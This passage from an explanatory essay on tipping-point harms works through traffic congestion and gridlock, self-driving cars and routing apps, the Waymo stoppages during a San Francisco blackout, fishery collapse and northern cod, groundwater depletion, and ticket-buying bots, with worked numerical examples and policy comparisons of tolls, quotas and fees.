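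Even a small drop in capacity would have large effects. In the earlier example, suppose the bottleneck's capacity falls by 10%, from 6,000 to 5,400 cars an hour, as soon as cars queue. After an hour the queue has 1,200 cars instead of 600, and the wait is over 13 minutes instead of six. When arrivals fall to 5,700 an hour, the queue keeps growing, although the same road could have handled that many cars before the rush. Because of this hysteresis, the queue shrinks only once arrivals fall below 5,400 an hour.

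### How a city centre tips

In a dense street network, cars queuing at one junction can block the junction behind it. Drivers turning left then wait behind drivers going straight, and exits clog when the most cars need to leave the district. The evidence for tipping is stronger for these networks than for a single highway.

In Geroliminis and Daganzo's data from December 2001, readings from any one detector were widely scattered because signals and queues change from minute to minute. When they averaged the readings from all the detectors, the scatter nearly disappeared and the points traced a single curve. Flow was highest when vehicles covered the detectors about 30% of the time, or roughly 55 vehicles per kilometre of lane. At about 5 pm on a Friday, the streets held more vehicles than that, and flow was below its maximum.

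The taxis made it possible to connect flow with what people want, which is to finish their trips. The total distance driven in the district divided by the number of trips completed stayed at about 2.3 kilometres all day, so if crowding halves the total distance that cars cover in an hour, it also halves the number of trips completed.

Rising delay can turn into gridlock. In a hypothetical district, the average trip is 3 kilometres long, and speed falls linearly with the number of cars, from 30 km/h on empty streets to zero at 10,000 cars.

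| Cars inside | Speed | Time per trip | Trips completed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 24 km/h | 7.5 minutes | 16,000 |
| 5,000 | 15 km/h | 12 minutes | 25,000 |
| 8,000 | 6 km/h | 30 minutes | 16,000 |

If 20,000 cars enter each hour, the district settles at about 2,760 cars, where as many leave as enter. If entries then jump to 30,000 an hour for less than 42 minutes, the district recovers once they return to 20,000. At 42 minutes it holds about 7,240 cars. Beyond that number it completes fewer than 20,000 trips an hour, so cars keep accumulating even after entries return to 20,000. If the surge lasts 46 minutes, the district holds 8,000 cars, and entries have to fall below 16,000 an hour before it starts to empty.

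Four minutes thus separate a bad rush hour from gridlock. In practice some drivers would give up or go around, which softens the result, and cars can't enter streets that are already full. The Yokohama curve showed no hysteresis, since flow at a given density was the same whether traffic was building up or easing. The invented district's curve has none either, but the district recovers badly because speed depends on how many cars are still inside from earlier entries.

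Yokohama's tidy curve may not hold elsewhere. *Properties of a well-defined Macroscopic Fundamental Diagram for urban traffic* finds that the curve depends heavily on how evenly cars are spread over the network. If half the streets are jammed and half are empty, the average density looks harmless while much of the traffic is stuck. Averaging over a whole city can also give a much shallower slope than measuring one crowded district. Kreindler's slope for Bangalore is several times shallower than the slope from the Yokohama taxi data.

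### What self-driving cars and routing apps add

Ordinary congestion limits itself because some people stay at home when traffic gets worse. *The autonomous vehicle parking problem* (Millard-Ball, 2019) describes a case in which congestion encourages driving instead. A self-driving car that has dropped off its owner can circle until the owner needs it again, and circling costs least per hour in a traffic jam, where the car moves slowly. Millard-Ball estimates that an electric car costs $1.98 an hour to run at 14 km/h and $0.48 at 2 km/h.

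He simulated this for downtown San Francisco. At each intersection, a cruising car turned onto the slowest available street, avoiding only those that were almost completely stuck. The cars did not communicate, yet they gathered on the same streets. Fewer than 4,000 of them, less than 15% of peak demand for parking downtown, slowed some streets to under 2 km/h. Cars that turned at random went about 5 km/h faster.

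Cruising would have been the cheapest choice for 40% of trips to downtown. When cars could cruise, park for free on streets further out or return home, the average cost of parking fell from $4.66 to $0.48 per trip. Millard-Ball estimated that this would more than double car travel to and within the area, mostly because cheap parking attracts more trips and only slightly because of the cruising.

He offers the result as an illustration rather than a forecast. The model leaves out several things that could reduce congestion. Garages would presumably cut their prices, cities would react, and a shared fleet of taxis would need less parking than privately owned cars. But the model also leaves out other traffic, which would make congestion worse, since the simulated streets contained only cruising cars and real ones would already be busy.

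A charge per kilometre would encourage cars that cruise to avoid parking fees to drive slowly, because a slow car covers little distance. Millard-Ball proposes charging for time spent on the street, moving or parked, alongside a charge for distance or energy. If parking costs $4 an hour and cruising costs $0.48, a charge of $3.52 an hour on cruising would make the two cost the same.

Requiring idle cars to park could have the same effect. In a simulation of ride-hailing in San Francisco, such a rule raised the number of passengers from 115 to 121 a minute and revenue by 22% (Fakhrmoosavi et al., 2023). A company with a large fleet might adopt the rule voluntarily because it suffers from the congestion its own idle cars cause, but an individual owner has no such incentive.

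*Negative externalities of GPS-enabled routing applications* (Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen, 2016) modelled how routing apps affect traffic in Los Angeles. In the model, as more drivers used apps, average travel times fell, but traffic moved onto local streets beside the highways. This helped drivers as a group but harmed people who live along those streets.

Drivers can lose too if an app gives everyone the same advice. Suppose 4,600 cars an hour use a highway with a capacity of 4,000 and a free-flow time of 20 minutes, while 200 use a parallel street with a capacity of 500 and a free-flow time of 22 minutes. The formula above gives travel times of 25.2 minutes on the highway and 22.1 on the street. If 250 drivers switch, both routes take 24.2 minutes and total travel time falls by almost 4%. If 600 switch, the street takes 43.6 minutes and total travel time is 5% higher than if nobody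 had switched.

Such a jam might be short, because live speed data would soon send later drivers back to the highway. But in Ezaki and colleagues' driving game, some of the language-model agents stayed crowded on one road for 100 rounds, which suggests that feedback alone does not reliably relieve crowding.

### The Waymo stoppages in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a power substation cut electricity to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) reported that many of Waymo's driverless taxis blocked streets. Some stopped with their hazard lights blinking instead of crossing intersections, and others stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing drivers to swerve around them. Waymo suspended service.

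Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the outage caused a spike in these requests. The requests backed up, some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

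One car stopping to ask at one broken light is harmless. But when a whole city's lights fail, many cars ask at once, and the staff can answer only so many requests a minute, just as a road can carry only so many cars. Waymo published no figures for its requests, staff or waiting times, so the numbers here are invented. If staff can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 come in, then after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and each new request takes seven and a half minutes to be answered.

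The explanation also comes only from Waymo. Reporters confirmed that the cars stopped, but not why. Techyes, in *Waymo san francisco power outage*, suggests that remote help needs wireless bandwidth that may be scarce in a blackout, and both explanations could be true. Waymo blames the dark traffic signals for most of the gridlock, which seems fair given that a third of the city's customers had no power.

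Accounts also differ on who ended it. Waymo wrote in its post that it decided to pause the service and send the cars back to their depots in waves. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie had called the company to ask for the cars' immediate removal after hearing that they were blocking emergency vehicles.

Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they cross dark intersections with less hesitation. That should reduce the number of requests for help, but only in failures the company has anticipated. After an earthquake or a network failure, the cars might again all need help at once. A more general safeguard would be for each car to do something safe when it gets no answer, such as pulling over before the intersection instead of waiting in it.

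### Tolls and limits on entry

In 1969, the economist William Vickrey worked out how a toll could eliminate the queue at a bottleneck. If drivers value their time at 30 cents a minute and would otherwise wait up to ten minutes at the height of rush hour, the toll can rise gradually to $3 at that moment and then fall again. Drivers spread out their arrivals so that the road is full but no queue forms. They pay the toll instead of losing time that nobody else gains, and the city can spend the money.

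In the standard version of this model, the right toll removes half of the cost of congestion, but Bangalore would gain far less. An earlier version of the study, Kreindler (2023), describes an experiment with 497 commuters, some of whom paid more if they drove close to the peak. In the morning, those who travelled before the peak left only three or four minutes earlier on average. Kreindler then ran a simulation using the commuters' preferences and the city's linear relationship between traffic and delay. The best possible tolls shortened the average trip by about two and a half minutes, but commuters lost most of that benefit by travelling at less convenient times.

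The shape of the curve explains much of this. If an extra trip does nearly as much harm at 8:30 as at 9:00, moving it achieves little. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 1, the gain from tolls would have been almost five times as large. The commuters may also have responded weakly because they were in an experiment. In a phone survey, about half the respondents did not remember how their charge worked.

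New York has charged most cars $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street since 5 January 2025. The charge is lower overnight, according to The Bond Buyer, but otherwise does not follow traffic. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme, published its results for 2025 a year later in MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026). CiTTi Magazine gives the main figures:

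| Measure | Change from a year earlier | Period in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering the zone | −11% | January to October |
| Distance driven in the zone | −7.1% | January to September |
| Speed in the zone | +4.6% | January to October |
| Morning rush-hour speed on crossings into the zone | +23% | January to October |

Speeds on the bridges and tunnels rose five times as much as speeds on the streets. This would be consistent with long queues forming at the crossings while delay inside the zone rises more gently, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that. Newser's *Turns Out NYC's Congestion Pricing Is Working Quite Well* cites New York Times figures showing that traffic sped up by 4.5% in the zone and 1.4% in the rest of the city. The charge may therefore account for only about three percentage points of the increase in the zone, unless it also reduced traffic elsewhere.

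New York's congestion price is a continuous penalty fixed in advance. 6sqft's *One year of congestion pricing in NYC* reports that it will rise to $12 in 2028 and $15 in 2031. These increases are scheduled, and the price does not respond to how many people want to drive in on a given day. If demand surges, more cars pay and enter, which is dangerous in a district that can tip into gridlock.

Limiting entry can help prevent gridlock. Ramp metering uses a traffic light on the slip road to let cars onto a highway a few at a time, so that the flow stays just below capacity. Perimeter control uses signals around the edge of a district to hold cars back when too many are inside. Geroliminis and Daganzo name Zurich as a city that already used a simple version, and argue that operators who knew the curve would know when to start holding cars back.

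Signals that cap the number of cars inside the invented district at 5,000 would prevent the gridlock. During the 46-minute surge, the cap takes effect after 21 minutes. From then on, 25,000 cars an hour get in, and the rest, which would otherwise have entered and got stuck, wait outside. At the end of the surge, about 2,080 cars are waiting. The longest wait is five minutes, and the queue clears 25 minutes after the surge ends.

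Close to the tipping point, a limit on cars entering the district is better than a toll by Weitzman's slope test. But cars held at the edge of the district need room to wait, and they can block the streets outside. A red light also delays a plumber with an emergency as much as a tourist with a free afternoon. A toll would deter the tourist more than the plumber, which is a reason to combine it with the limit.

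If queues reduce capacity, tolls and metering can each benefit drivers directly. Fosgerau and Small modelled a bottleneck with two levels of capacity and compared a continuously changing toll, a toll with a few steps, and metering. Each could prevent the period of reduced capacity and leave travellers better off, even if they got no benefit from the toll revenue. This result depends on the capacity drop that Anderson and Davis did not find, so it is a stronger argument for these measures in crowded city centres than on highways in general.

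### A rule for a routing assistant

For everyday trips, a routing assistant should use a continuous penalty that rises with traffic. It can choose the route with the lowest *t* + *we*, where *t* is the user's own travel time, *e* is the delay that the trip adds for others, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. Both times depend on the road and the hour. If a toll already charges for this delay, the assistant should count the toll as a cost to the user and leave out *we* to avoid counting the delay twice.

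In the example with the highway and the parallel street, both routes take 24.2 minutes after 250 drivers have switched, so a purely selfish assistant has no reason to prefer either. One more car on the highway adds 16.8 minutes to other drivers' total travel time, while one more on the street adds 8.7. With *w* = 1, assistants would move another 60 drivers to the street, and trips there would then take 1.6 minutes longer than on the highway.

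That would save only about three seconds per driver on average. Sending 600 drivers to the street instead of 250 adds more than two minutes per driver. With these numbers, a company that routes many people can do far more good by counting how many it sends each way than by asking any of them to make sacrifices. It should decide how many drivers to send to each road, pick them at random, and have them take turns if one road is slower. *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (Çolak, Lima and González, 2016) also found, in data from five cities, that giving moderate weight to other people's time achieves much of the possible saving.

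The gain may be larger when the user can travel later. At the bottleneck described earlier, a car that arrives as the queue starts adds three hours of delay for other people, while one that arrives after the queue clears adds none. An assistant could ask whether the trip can wait, but it should not suggest the same later time to everyone, since that would only move the queue.

The formula doesn't count noise or danger on residential streets, so the assistant needs a separate penalty for using them as shortcuts. The assistant also shouldn't rely on the formula near a tipping point, because it can't see how many cars are in a district, and a small error in *e* produces a large error in the result when traffic is about to lock up. The city should set the limit on cars in a district and announce when it is reached, and assistants should then stop sending cars there. Ambulances and people on their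 way to hospital still have to get through, so the city needs an exemption that an assistant can't claim merely because its user is late.

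## Fisheries from overharvest to stock collapse

Overfishing is a stock harm. Its effects carry over from year to year, unlike those of a traffic jam, because fish caught this year cannot breed next year. Whether the stock collapses depends on the biology of the fish and on how the fleet decides what to catch.

The standard model comes from the biologist Milner Schaefer, who published it in 1954. A stock of *S* tonnes grows each year by

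growth = *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*)

where *r* is the growth rate of a very small stock and *K* is the largest stock that the waters can support. A small stock produces few young and a crowded one runs short of food, so growth is highest in between. The slope of the growth curve is *r*(1 − 2*S*/*K*), which is zero at *S* = *K*/2. Growth there is *rK*/4, the maximum sustainable yield. With *r* = 0.4 and *K* = 1,000 tonnes, that is 100 tonnes a year from a stock of 500.

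### A fixed catch or a fixed share

Suppose the fleet takes 90 tonnes every year. Growth equals the catch when the stock is about 658 or 342 tonnes, but only the larger stock is stable. If the stock dips slightly below 658 tonnes, growth exceeds the catch and the stock recovers. The tipping point is 342 tonnes, because below that level growth is less than the catch and the stock shrinks further every year.

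An annual catch of 110 tonnes exceeds growth at every stock size, so the stock shrinks every year, but it can take decades to collapse. A stock that starts at 1,000 tonnes falls to 600 after ten years, 487 after 20 and 367 after 30. It disappears in the fortieth year, and until then the fleet lands its full 110 tonnes every year.

If the fleet instead takes a fixed share *h* of the stock, the stock settles at *K*(1 − *h*/*r*).

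| Taken each year | Stock settles at (tonnes) | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Collapse follows below (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 tonnes | 724 | 80 | 276 |
| 90 tonnes | 658 | 90 | 342 |
| 99 tonnes | 550 | 99 | 450 |
| 110 tonnes | 0 | None lasts | Any stock |
| 10% of the stock | 750 | 75 | No such point |
| 20% of the stock | 500 | 100 | No such point |
| 22% of the stock | 450 | 99 | No such point |
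| 30% of the stock | 250 | 75 | No such point |

Raising the share of the stock caught each year from 20% to 22% reduces the annual catch by one tonne, while raising a fixed annual catch from 99 tonnes to 101 eventually wipes out the stock. Catching a share of 40% or more would also wipe out the stock, but catches would shrink along the way and give people time to react.

The difference is clearest after a bad year. A fixed catch of 90 tonnes and a fixed share of 13.7% of the stock both lead to a stock of 658 tonnes and a yearly catch of 90. If disease then kills half the fish, the fleet with the fixed share lands 45 tonnes the next year, and the stock is back above 500 tonnes within six years. The fleet with the fixed catch keeps taking 90 tonnes. Its stock drops by less than two tonnes in the first year after the disease, too little for any survey to detect, but the stock is gone in the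 twenty-third year.

The same stock therefore has a tipping point under a fixed catch but not under the other harvesting rule. A fixed catch also produces hysteresis. Once the stock has fallen to 200 tonnes, it grows by only 64 tonnes a year, so the catch has to drop below 64 tonnes a year before the stock can recover.

### Why boats keep coming

In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), the economist H. Scott Gordon explained why an open-access fishery, which anyone may enter, ends up making nobody much money. People add boats as long as a boat earns more than it costs to run, and they ignore the fish that their boat takes from everyone else.

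In Schaefer's model, suppose each boat catches 1% of the stock a year and costs $3,000 a year to run, and fish sells for $1,000 a tonne. People stop adding boats once the stock is down to 300 tonnes, because each boat's catch is then worth only the $3,000 it costs to run. At that point, 28 boats land 84 tonnes a year and make no profit. With half as many boats, the stock would settle at 650 tonnes and the fleet would land more fish, 91 tonnes a year, for an annual profit of $49,000.

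A fifteenth boat would land 6.25 tonnes a year and reduce the other boats' combined catch by 3.5 tonnes. A twenty-ninth would land 2.75 tonnes and reduce the others' catch by 7 tonnes. The damage curve is therefore convex, and a continuous penalty works well. A fee of about $540 on every tonne landed would keep the fleet at 14 boats.

Real fisheries waste money on a similar scale. *The collapse of North Atlantic Cod* (Pannell Discussions, 2015) quotes a 2008 World Bank report that put the loss at about $50 billion a year. The bank thought that if stocks were rebuilt, the world's fleets could land the same catch with about half the effort, which is close to what Gordon's reasoning predicts. Both of the bank's figures are now old.

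### When small stocks stop growing

Schaefer's model gives optimistic predictions of recovery because a stock's percentage growth rate in the model is highest when the stock is small. Without fishing, a stock of 50 tonnes grows by 38% in the first year and passes 500 tonnes in nine years.

Under depensation, by contrast, each fish contributes less growth when the stock is small. Cod may struggle to find mates, or seals may eat about as many cod as before, which puts each remaining fish at greater risk. In severe cases, a small stock shrinks even if nobody fishes. If growth is *r*(*S* − 100)(1 − *S*/*K*), a stock of 50 tonnes loses 19 tonnes in the first year.

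Depensation also removes the protection that came from harvesting a fixed share of the stock. With this growth formula, a fleet that takes 18% each year can hold the stock at 400 tonnes, but the stock collapses if it ever drops below 250 tonnes. At 19%, the stock collapses from any starting point, and a manager who relied on Schaefer's original formula would have chosen 20%.

The evidence for depensation in cod is mixed. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman, in *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, compared 20 cod stocks and found that spawners could still produce many potential replacements when few spawners remained. They concluded that weak resilience at low numbers did not cause the collapses. But this result covers only reproduction, and a small stock can also fail to recover because too many of its older fish die.

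### The northern cod

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland. Catches peaked at 810,000 tonnes in 1968, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's latest assessment, *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026). Foreign fleets took most of that catch. By 1978, the catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes (Baird, Bishop and Murphy, *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, 1991).

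Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and cut foreign allocations. It also fished below its usual target rate so that the stock could rebuild. By 1984 the total weight of cod was about two and a half times its mid-1970s low. From 1982 the fleets landed between 230,000 and 266,000 tonnes a year.

Then the government's scientists found that they had badly misjudged the stock. Their 1987 assessment put it at about 1.5 million tonnes. Baird and colleagues, who worked on the assessments, wrote that the true figure for 1986 was only about 60% of the 1987 estimate. They gave several reasons:

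- Commercial catch rates more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but partly because the fleet had become more efficient.
- Research surveys always pointed to a smaller stock than the catch rates did. The assessors usually picked a number halfway between, with no good reason for giving the two equal weight.
- The 1986 survey found far more cod than those of 1984 and 1985. Cold water offered an explanation for the two low readings, so the assessors trusted the high one, which turned out to be the mistake.

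Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, cautions that people have drawn lessons from the collapse without checking all of them against the data, and he tests the one about catch rates.

Canada's target was a fishing rate, which amounts to a fixed share of the stock, so overestimating the stock means taking more than that share. In Schaefer's model, a fleet that aims to take 20% of the stock but overestimates its size by about two-thirds actually takes 33%. The stock then settles at 167 tonnes instead of 500, and the catch at 56 tonnes instead of 100.

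When the scientists corrected their estimate, the target rate implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes for 1989. The government set the quota at 235,000 tonnes, expecting this to keep the stock about level for the year, and the fleets landed about 250,000. In effect, Canada moved from catching a fixed share of the stock to something closer to catching a fixed tonnage, just as the stock was shrinking.

The government closed the cod fishery in 1992, but the spawning stock kept falling until 1995. Scientists still disagree about how much of the decline fishing caused. In Fisheries and Oceans Canada's current model, natural deaths among cod aged five and over rose sharply between 1992 and 1994, to a rate that would kill about 92% of them in a year. The water was extremely cold, and capelin, the small fish that cod mainly eat, had collapsed in 1991.

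Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, pointed out that the early case for natural deaths as the cause of the collapse assumed that survey errors in counting one age group were unrelated to errors in counting the others. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, also tested whether too few young fish had joined the stock. They found no such shortage across six Canadian cod populations that had collapsed by 1993, using a test that would almost certainly have detected an overall drop of 20%. Young cod died at higher rates when fishing killed more adults, which would be consistent with crews throwing small fish overboard.

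The explanations are compatible, because decades of heavy fishing left the cod stock small, and a few very bad years would do far more damage to a small stock than to a large one.

### How far the cod have recovered

Under Schaefer's model, a stock like this should have recovered in about a decade. The moratorium lasted 32 years, and small inshore fisheries operated in most of those years. The spawning stock grew mainly between 2010 and 2016, stalled until 2024, and then rose from 338,000 tonnes to 542,000 (95% confidence interval 423,000 to 696,000) by the start of 2026.

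Fisheries and Oceans Canada gives the cod stock a 70% chance of being in its "healthy zone". That zone starts at about 475,000 tonnes of spawning stock, which is 80% of the amount that would give the maximum sustainable yield. After 1977, managers were aiming for 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes. The methods have changed so much that these figures are only roughly comparable, but a fisher from 1960 would probably not call today's stock recovered. In 1968, fleets caught more cod than the whole spawning stock weighs now.

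Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026), a statement by a conservation charity, attributes the new label largely to changes in the reference points and the stock estimate. The official assessment partly supports this, since it found that the stock's apparent status has improved more than its biomass. But Oceana goes too far in denying any meaningful increase, because the same model, applied to every year, shows 60% more spawning cod in 2026 than in 2024. That rise is itself somewhat uncertain, because the 2025 survey was incomplete and the scientists left out recent tagging data that conflicted with the other data.

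The fishery reopened in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, which the government raised to 38,000 in 2025, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. In June 2026, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced 59,000. Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) puts total removals above 65,000 tonnes once foreign fleets and people fishing for their own food are included, which is close to the third row of the official projections:

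| Removals per year (tonnes) | Chance of a smaller stock in 2029 | Chance of being in the critical zone in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 1% |
| 42,867 | 36% | 3% |
| 64,301 | 44% | 5% |
| 85,734 | 53% | 8% |

The risk rises fairly steadily with the catch, but there could still be a tipping point. Uncertainty about the stock spreads the risk over a wide range of catches, just as uncertainty about a server's breaking point spreads the risk of failure over a range of loads.

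### How often stocks collapse and recover

Other Canadian cod have done much worse. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) estimates that cod in the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence are at 30% of the limit below which it considers a stock critically low, and they have been below it since 1990. Cod off southern Newfoundland have been critically low since 2000, and *New Data on 3Ps Cod Stock Shows Lowest Levels in History* (Fagan, 2026) reports that they are now at a record low with no sign of recovery. A stock off southwestern Nova Scotia was at 24% of its limit in 2025, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024* (2026).

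*The dynamics of collapse in world fisheries* (Mullon, Fréon and Cury, 2005) examined half a century of worldwide catch records and classed about a quarter of the fisheries as collapsed. In roughly a fifth of those collapses, catches stayed high and stable for years, then dropped suddenly, much like those of the fleet that lands 110 tonnes until the end. Catch records somewhat overstate the number of collapses, because catches also fall when a government tightens quotas or demand drops.

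Recovery depends a lot on the species and on how quickly people react. *Collapse and recovery of marine fishes* (Hutchings, 2000) examined 90 stocks and found that many cod, haddock and flatfish had recovered little or not at all 15 years after a steep decline. Herring and their relatives did better. *Effective fisheries management instrumental in improving fish stock status* (Hilborn et al., 2020) found that the stocks scientists regularly assess, which supply about half of the world's catch, were growing on average. But these are also the most carefully managed stocks.

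### Closing a fishery by degrees

Many fisheries agencies now use a harvest control rule, which sets in advance how the permitted catch changes with the size of the stock. A typical rule has two reference points for stock size. Above the upper one, the fleet may take the maximum permitted share of the stock. Between the two, that share shrinks as the stock does, and below the lower one it is zero.

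Canada's two points for northern cod are at 80% and 40% of the spawning stock that gives the maximum sustainable yield. In the Schaefer example, those would be 400 and 200 tonnes. If the full share is 20%, the fleet may take 80 tonnes from a stock of 400. At 300 tonnes, the share halves to 10%, so the fleet may take 30 tonnes, and at 200 tonnes fishing stops.

In practice, this is a mixed rule, with restraint that increases gradually while the damage is still reversible and a hard stop that protects the stock near a possible tipping point. Fishers may also face something like a price per tonne. Under individual transferable quotas, each fisher owns part of the permitted catch and can sell it, so using a tonne of quota means giving up what someone else would pay for it. That price tends to rise when the total permitted catch shrinks. New Zealand has run such a system since 1986, and Newell,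 Sanchirico and Kerr (2002) studied more than 150 of its quota markets in *Fishing Quota Markets*.

The rule depends on an accurate stock estimate. Suppose the true stock is 240 tonnes but scientists put it at 400, an error as large as the one in 1987. The rule then permits a catch of 80 tonnes when it should permit about 10, and the stock shrinks by 7 tonnes instead of growing by 63. Setting the upper reference point higher would help, because cuts would start earlier.

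A government can also adopt the reference points without the rest of the rule. Fisheries and Oceans Canada has not defined a maximum removal rate for northern cod, so each year's quota is still a matter of judgement. In 2026 the minister chose a harvest rate of 12%.

### A fee for each fish or a quota

Regulators nearly always limit how much fish people may land. Weitzman (2002), in *Landing Fees vs Harvest Quotas with Uncertain Fish Stocks*, argued for charging a fee on landed fish instead. In his model, the regulator must set the fee or quota before anyone knows how many young fish will join the stock, and the fee works better under that uncertainty.

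In Gordon's example, catching one more tonne costs $300,000 divided by the remaining stock in tonnes, because fish are harder to find when there are fewer of them. If fish sells for $1,000 a tonne and the fee is $400 a tonne, crews stop when the next tonne costs $600 to catch. That happens when 500 tonnes remain, however many fish there were at the start of the season.

| Stock at the start of the season (tonnes) | Left under a fee of $400 | Left under a quota of 100 tonnes |
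|---|---|---|
| 480 | 480 | 380 |
| 600 | 500 | 500 |
| 700 | 500 | 600 |

In a bad year, the fee stops all fishing, while the quota lets the fleet take 100 tonnes from a stock too small to sustain that catch. Under the fee, the regulator doesn't need to know the size of the stock, because crews learn that fish are scarce when their nets come up empty.

The fee fails, however, when the price of fish or the cost of catching it changes. If the price rises to $1,400, crews keep fishing until only 300 tonnes are left. If a better fish finder halves the cost of catching each tonne, they stop at 250. A quota holds the catch at 100 tonnes in both cases.

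The replies to Weitzman centre on this weakness. Jensen and Vestergaard considered a regulator who is unsure about the fleet's costs but not about the fish. Their answer depends on the species. Herring swim in dense shoals, so a boat's costs hardly depend on the total number of herring. For such fish, they concluded that the slope test from Weitzman's 1974 paper still works and that a tax can be the better choice. Cod are more spread out, so costs depend on both the catch and the stock, and the formula becomes too complicated for them to determine which rule does better.

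Hansen (2008), in a comment on *Prices versus Quantities in Fisheries Models*, objected even to the result for herring, arguing that it rested on a false assumption and that quotas are always better for shoaling fish that boats need not search for. A fee is also risky in practice for such species, because if the last shoal is as cheap to catch as the first, poor catches will not make crews stop in time.

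Hansen and Jensen (2017), in *Regulating fisheries under uncertainty*, combined several kinds of uncertainty in one model and found that quotas work better than fees whenever the main uncertainty is about the fishery's basic economics, which they think is true for most regulators. A report also called *Prices versus Quantities* adds that Weitzman's result does not apply to fisheries like cod if each extra tonne costs more to catch than the one before. But it cites work that favours fees when the regulator doesn't know how many people are breaking the rules.

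Governments have chosen quotas over taxes. Jensen and Vestergaard cite a count from 2000 that found about 55 fisheries with individual quotas and none with taxes. The reasons may be more political than economic. Under a tax, fishers hand the state much of the profit they would keep under a quota, and in many countries it is hard to change a tax every year.

A harvest control rule has part of the fee's advantage, since it also cuts the catch when fish are scarce. But it does so only as fast as scientists can measure the stock, so the case for a fee is strongest where surveys are poor and prices are steady.

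### What better fish-finding does

For decades, fishing boats have used sonar to find fish. Tuna fleets now also release drifting rafts with buoys that measure the amount of fish underneath and report it by satellite. The effect of these tools depends on the rules the fleet fishes under.

If a fish finder doubles the share of the stock that each boat in Gordon's example catches, a boat can cover its costs with half as many fish in the sea. Under open access, the stock then falls from 300 tonnes to 150, the catch falls from 84 tonnes to 51, and profits stay at zero. With a well-chosen quota, the stock and the catch stay the same and the fleet needs only half as many boats.

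Better equipment can also hide a decline by raising catch rates, and this misled the assessors of northern cod. In winter, trawlers fished where the cod gathered to spawn. A crew that knows where the last dense groups are can fill its nets until shortly before the stock collapses.

AI that plans fishing trips or interprets sonar would presumably work in the same way, by making fish cheaper to find. We can't estimate from the cod record how much AI would add to this effect. Simulated fisheries run by language models test whether the models limit their catch, which is a separate question.

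### Groundwater, where most of the damage is gradual

A farmer who pumps from a shared aquifer lowers the water table for everyone with a well nearby, so they all need more energy to lift their water. A typical electric pump uses about 4 kilowatt-hours to raise 1,000 cubic metres of water by one metre.

Suppose an aquifer covers 100 square kilometres and each cubic metre of ground yields a tenth of a cubic metre of water. If one farmer pumps a million cubic metres more than the rain replaces, the water table drops by 10 centimetres. Users who together pump 50 million cubic metres a year then need an extra 20,000 kilowatt-hours a year to lift the water, which costs them $2,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Each cubic metre overdrawn therefore adds a fifth of a cent to their yearly costs until the aquifer refills. Overdrawing another million cubic metres does about the same harm, so this part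 of the damage curve is close to a straight line.

Regulation may achieve little against damage like this. *Competition versus optimal control in groundwater pumping* (Gisser and Sánchez, 1980) modelled the Pecos Basin in New Mexico and found that the best possible controls were hardly better than letting farmers pump as they liked. But the model counted only the cost of lifting water.

Some of the damage can't be undone. Many aquifers contain layers of clay that water pressure helps hold open. As long as the water stays above its lowest past level, the clay shrinks only slightly and swells again when the water returns. If the water falls below that level, the grains pack together permanently, the land sinks, and the clay can hold less water. In one part of California's San Joaquin Valley, the ground sank more than eight metres between 1925 and 1977.

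Near the coast, salt water is the bigger danger. Fresh water floats on the slightly denser seawater below it, and for every metre the water table stands above sea level, about 40 metres of fresh water lie below sea level. Lowering the table by one metre therefore eventually raises the salt water by about 40 metres. A well that reaches 60 metres below sea level turns salty once the table is less than 1.5 metres above sea level. Flushing the salt out can take decades.

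Groundwater therefore suits a mixed rule, with a small charge per cubic metre to cover the extra cost of lifting water and a minimum water level to limit clay compaction and keep out salt water. California's Sustainable Groundwater Management Act of 2014 requires local agencies to set minimum thresholds for both kinds of damage. The minimum level needs some margin because clay can keep draining and compacting for years after pumping stops.

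## Ticket and product bots and the loss to ordinary buyers

A stadium has a fixed number of seats, unlike an overfished stock, which can grow back. When a reseller's bot, a program that buys automatically, gets a ticket, someone who would have bought it at the original price does not. The stadium may still be full, but different people attend and they pay different prices. Damage here therefore means the number of tickets that ordinary buyers lose to resellers.

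### Why the first bots do the most harm

Suppose a seller allots 10,000 tickets at random among all attempts to buy one, and fans make 40,000 attempts. If bots make *B* attempts, the expected damage is

tickets lost = 10,000 × *B*/(*B* + 40,000)

| Bot attempts | Tickets lost to bots | Chance that a fan's attempt succeeds | Tickets lost to one more bot attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.25 |
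| 10,000 | 2,000 | 20% | 0.16 |
| 40,000 | 5,000 | 12.5% | 0.06 |
| 160,000 | 8,000 | 5% | 0.01 |

This damage curve is concave. The first 10,000 bot attempts take one ticket for every five attempts, and the last 120,000 take one for every 40, because by then bots are mostly taking tickets from each other. A seller who tolerates 10,000 bot attempts and blocks the rest therefore lets through the ones that do the most harm per attempt.

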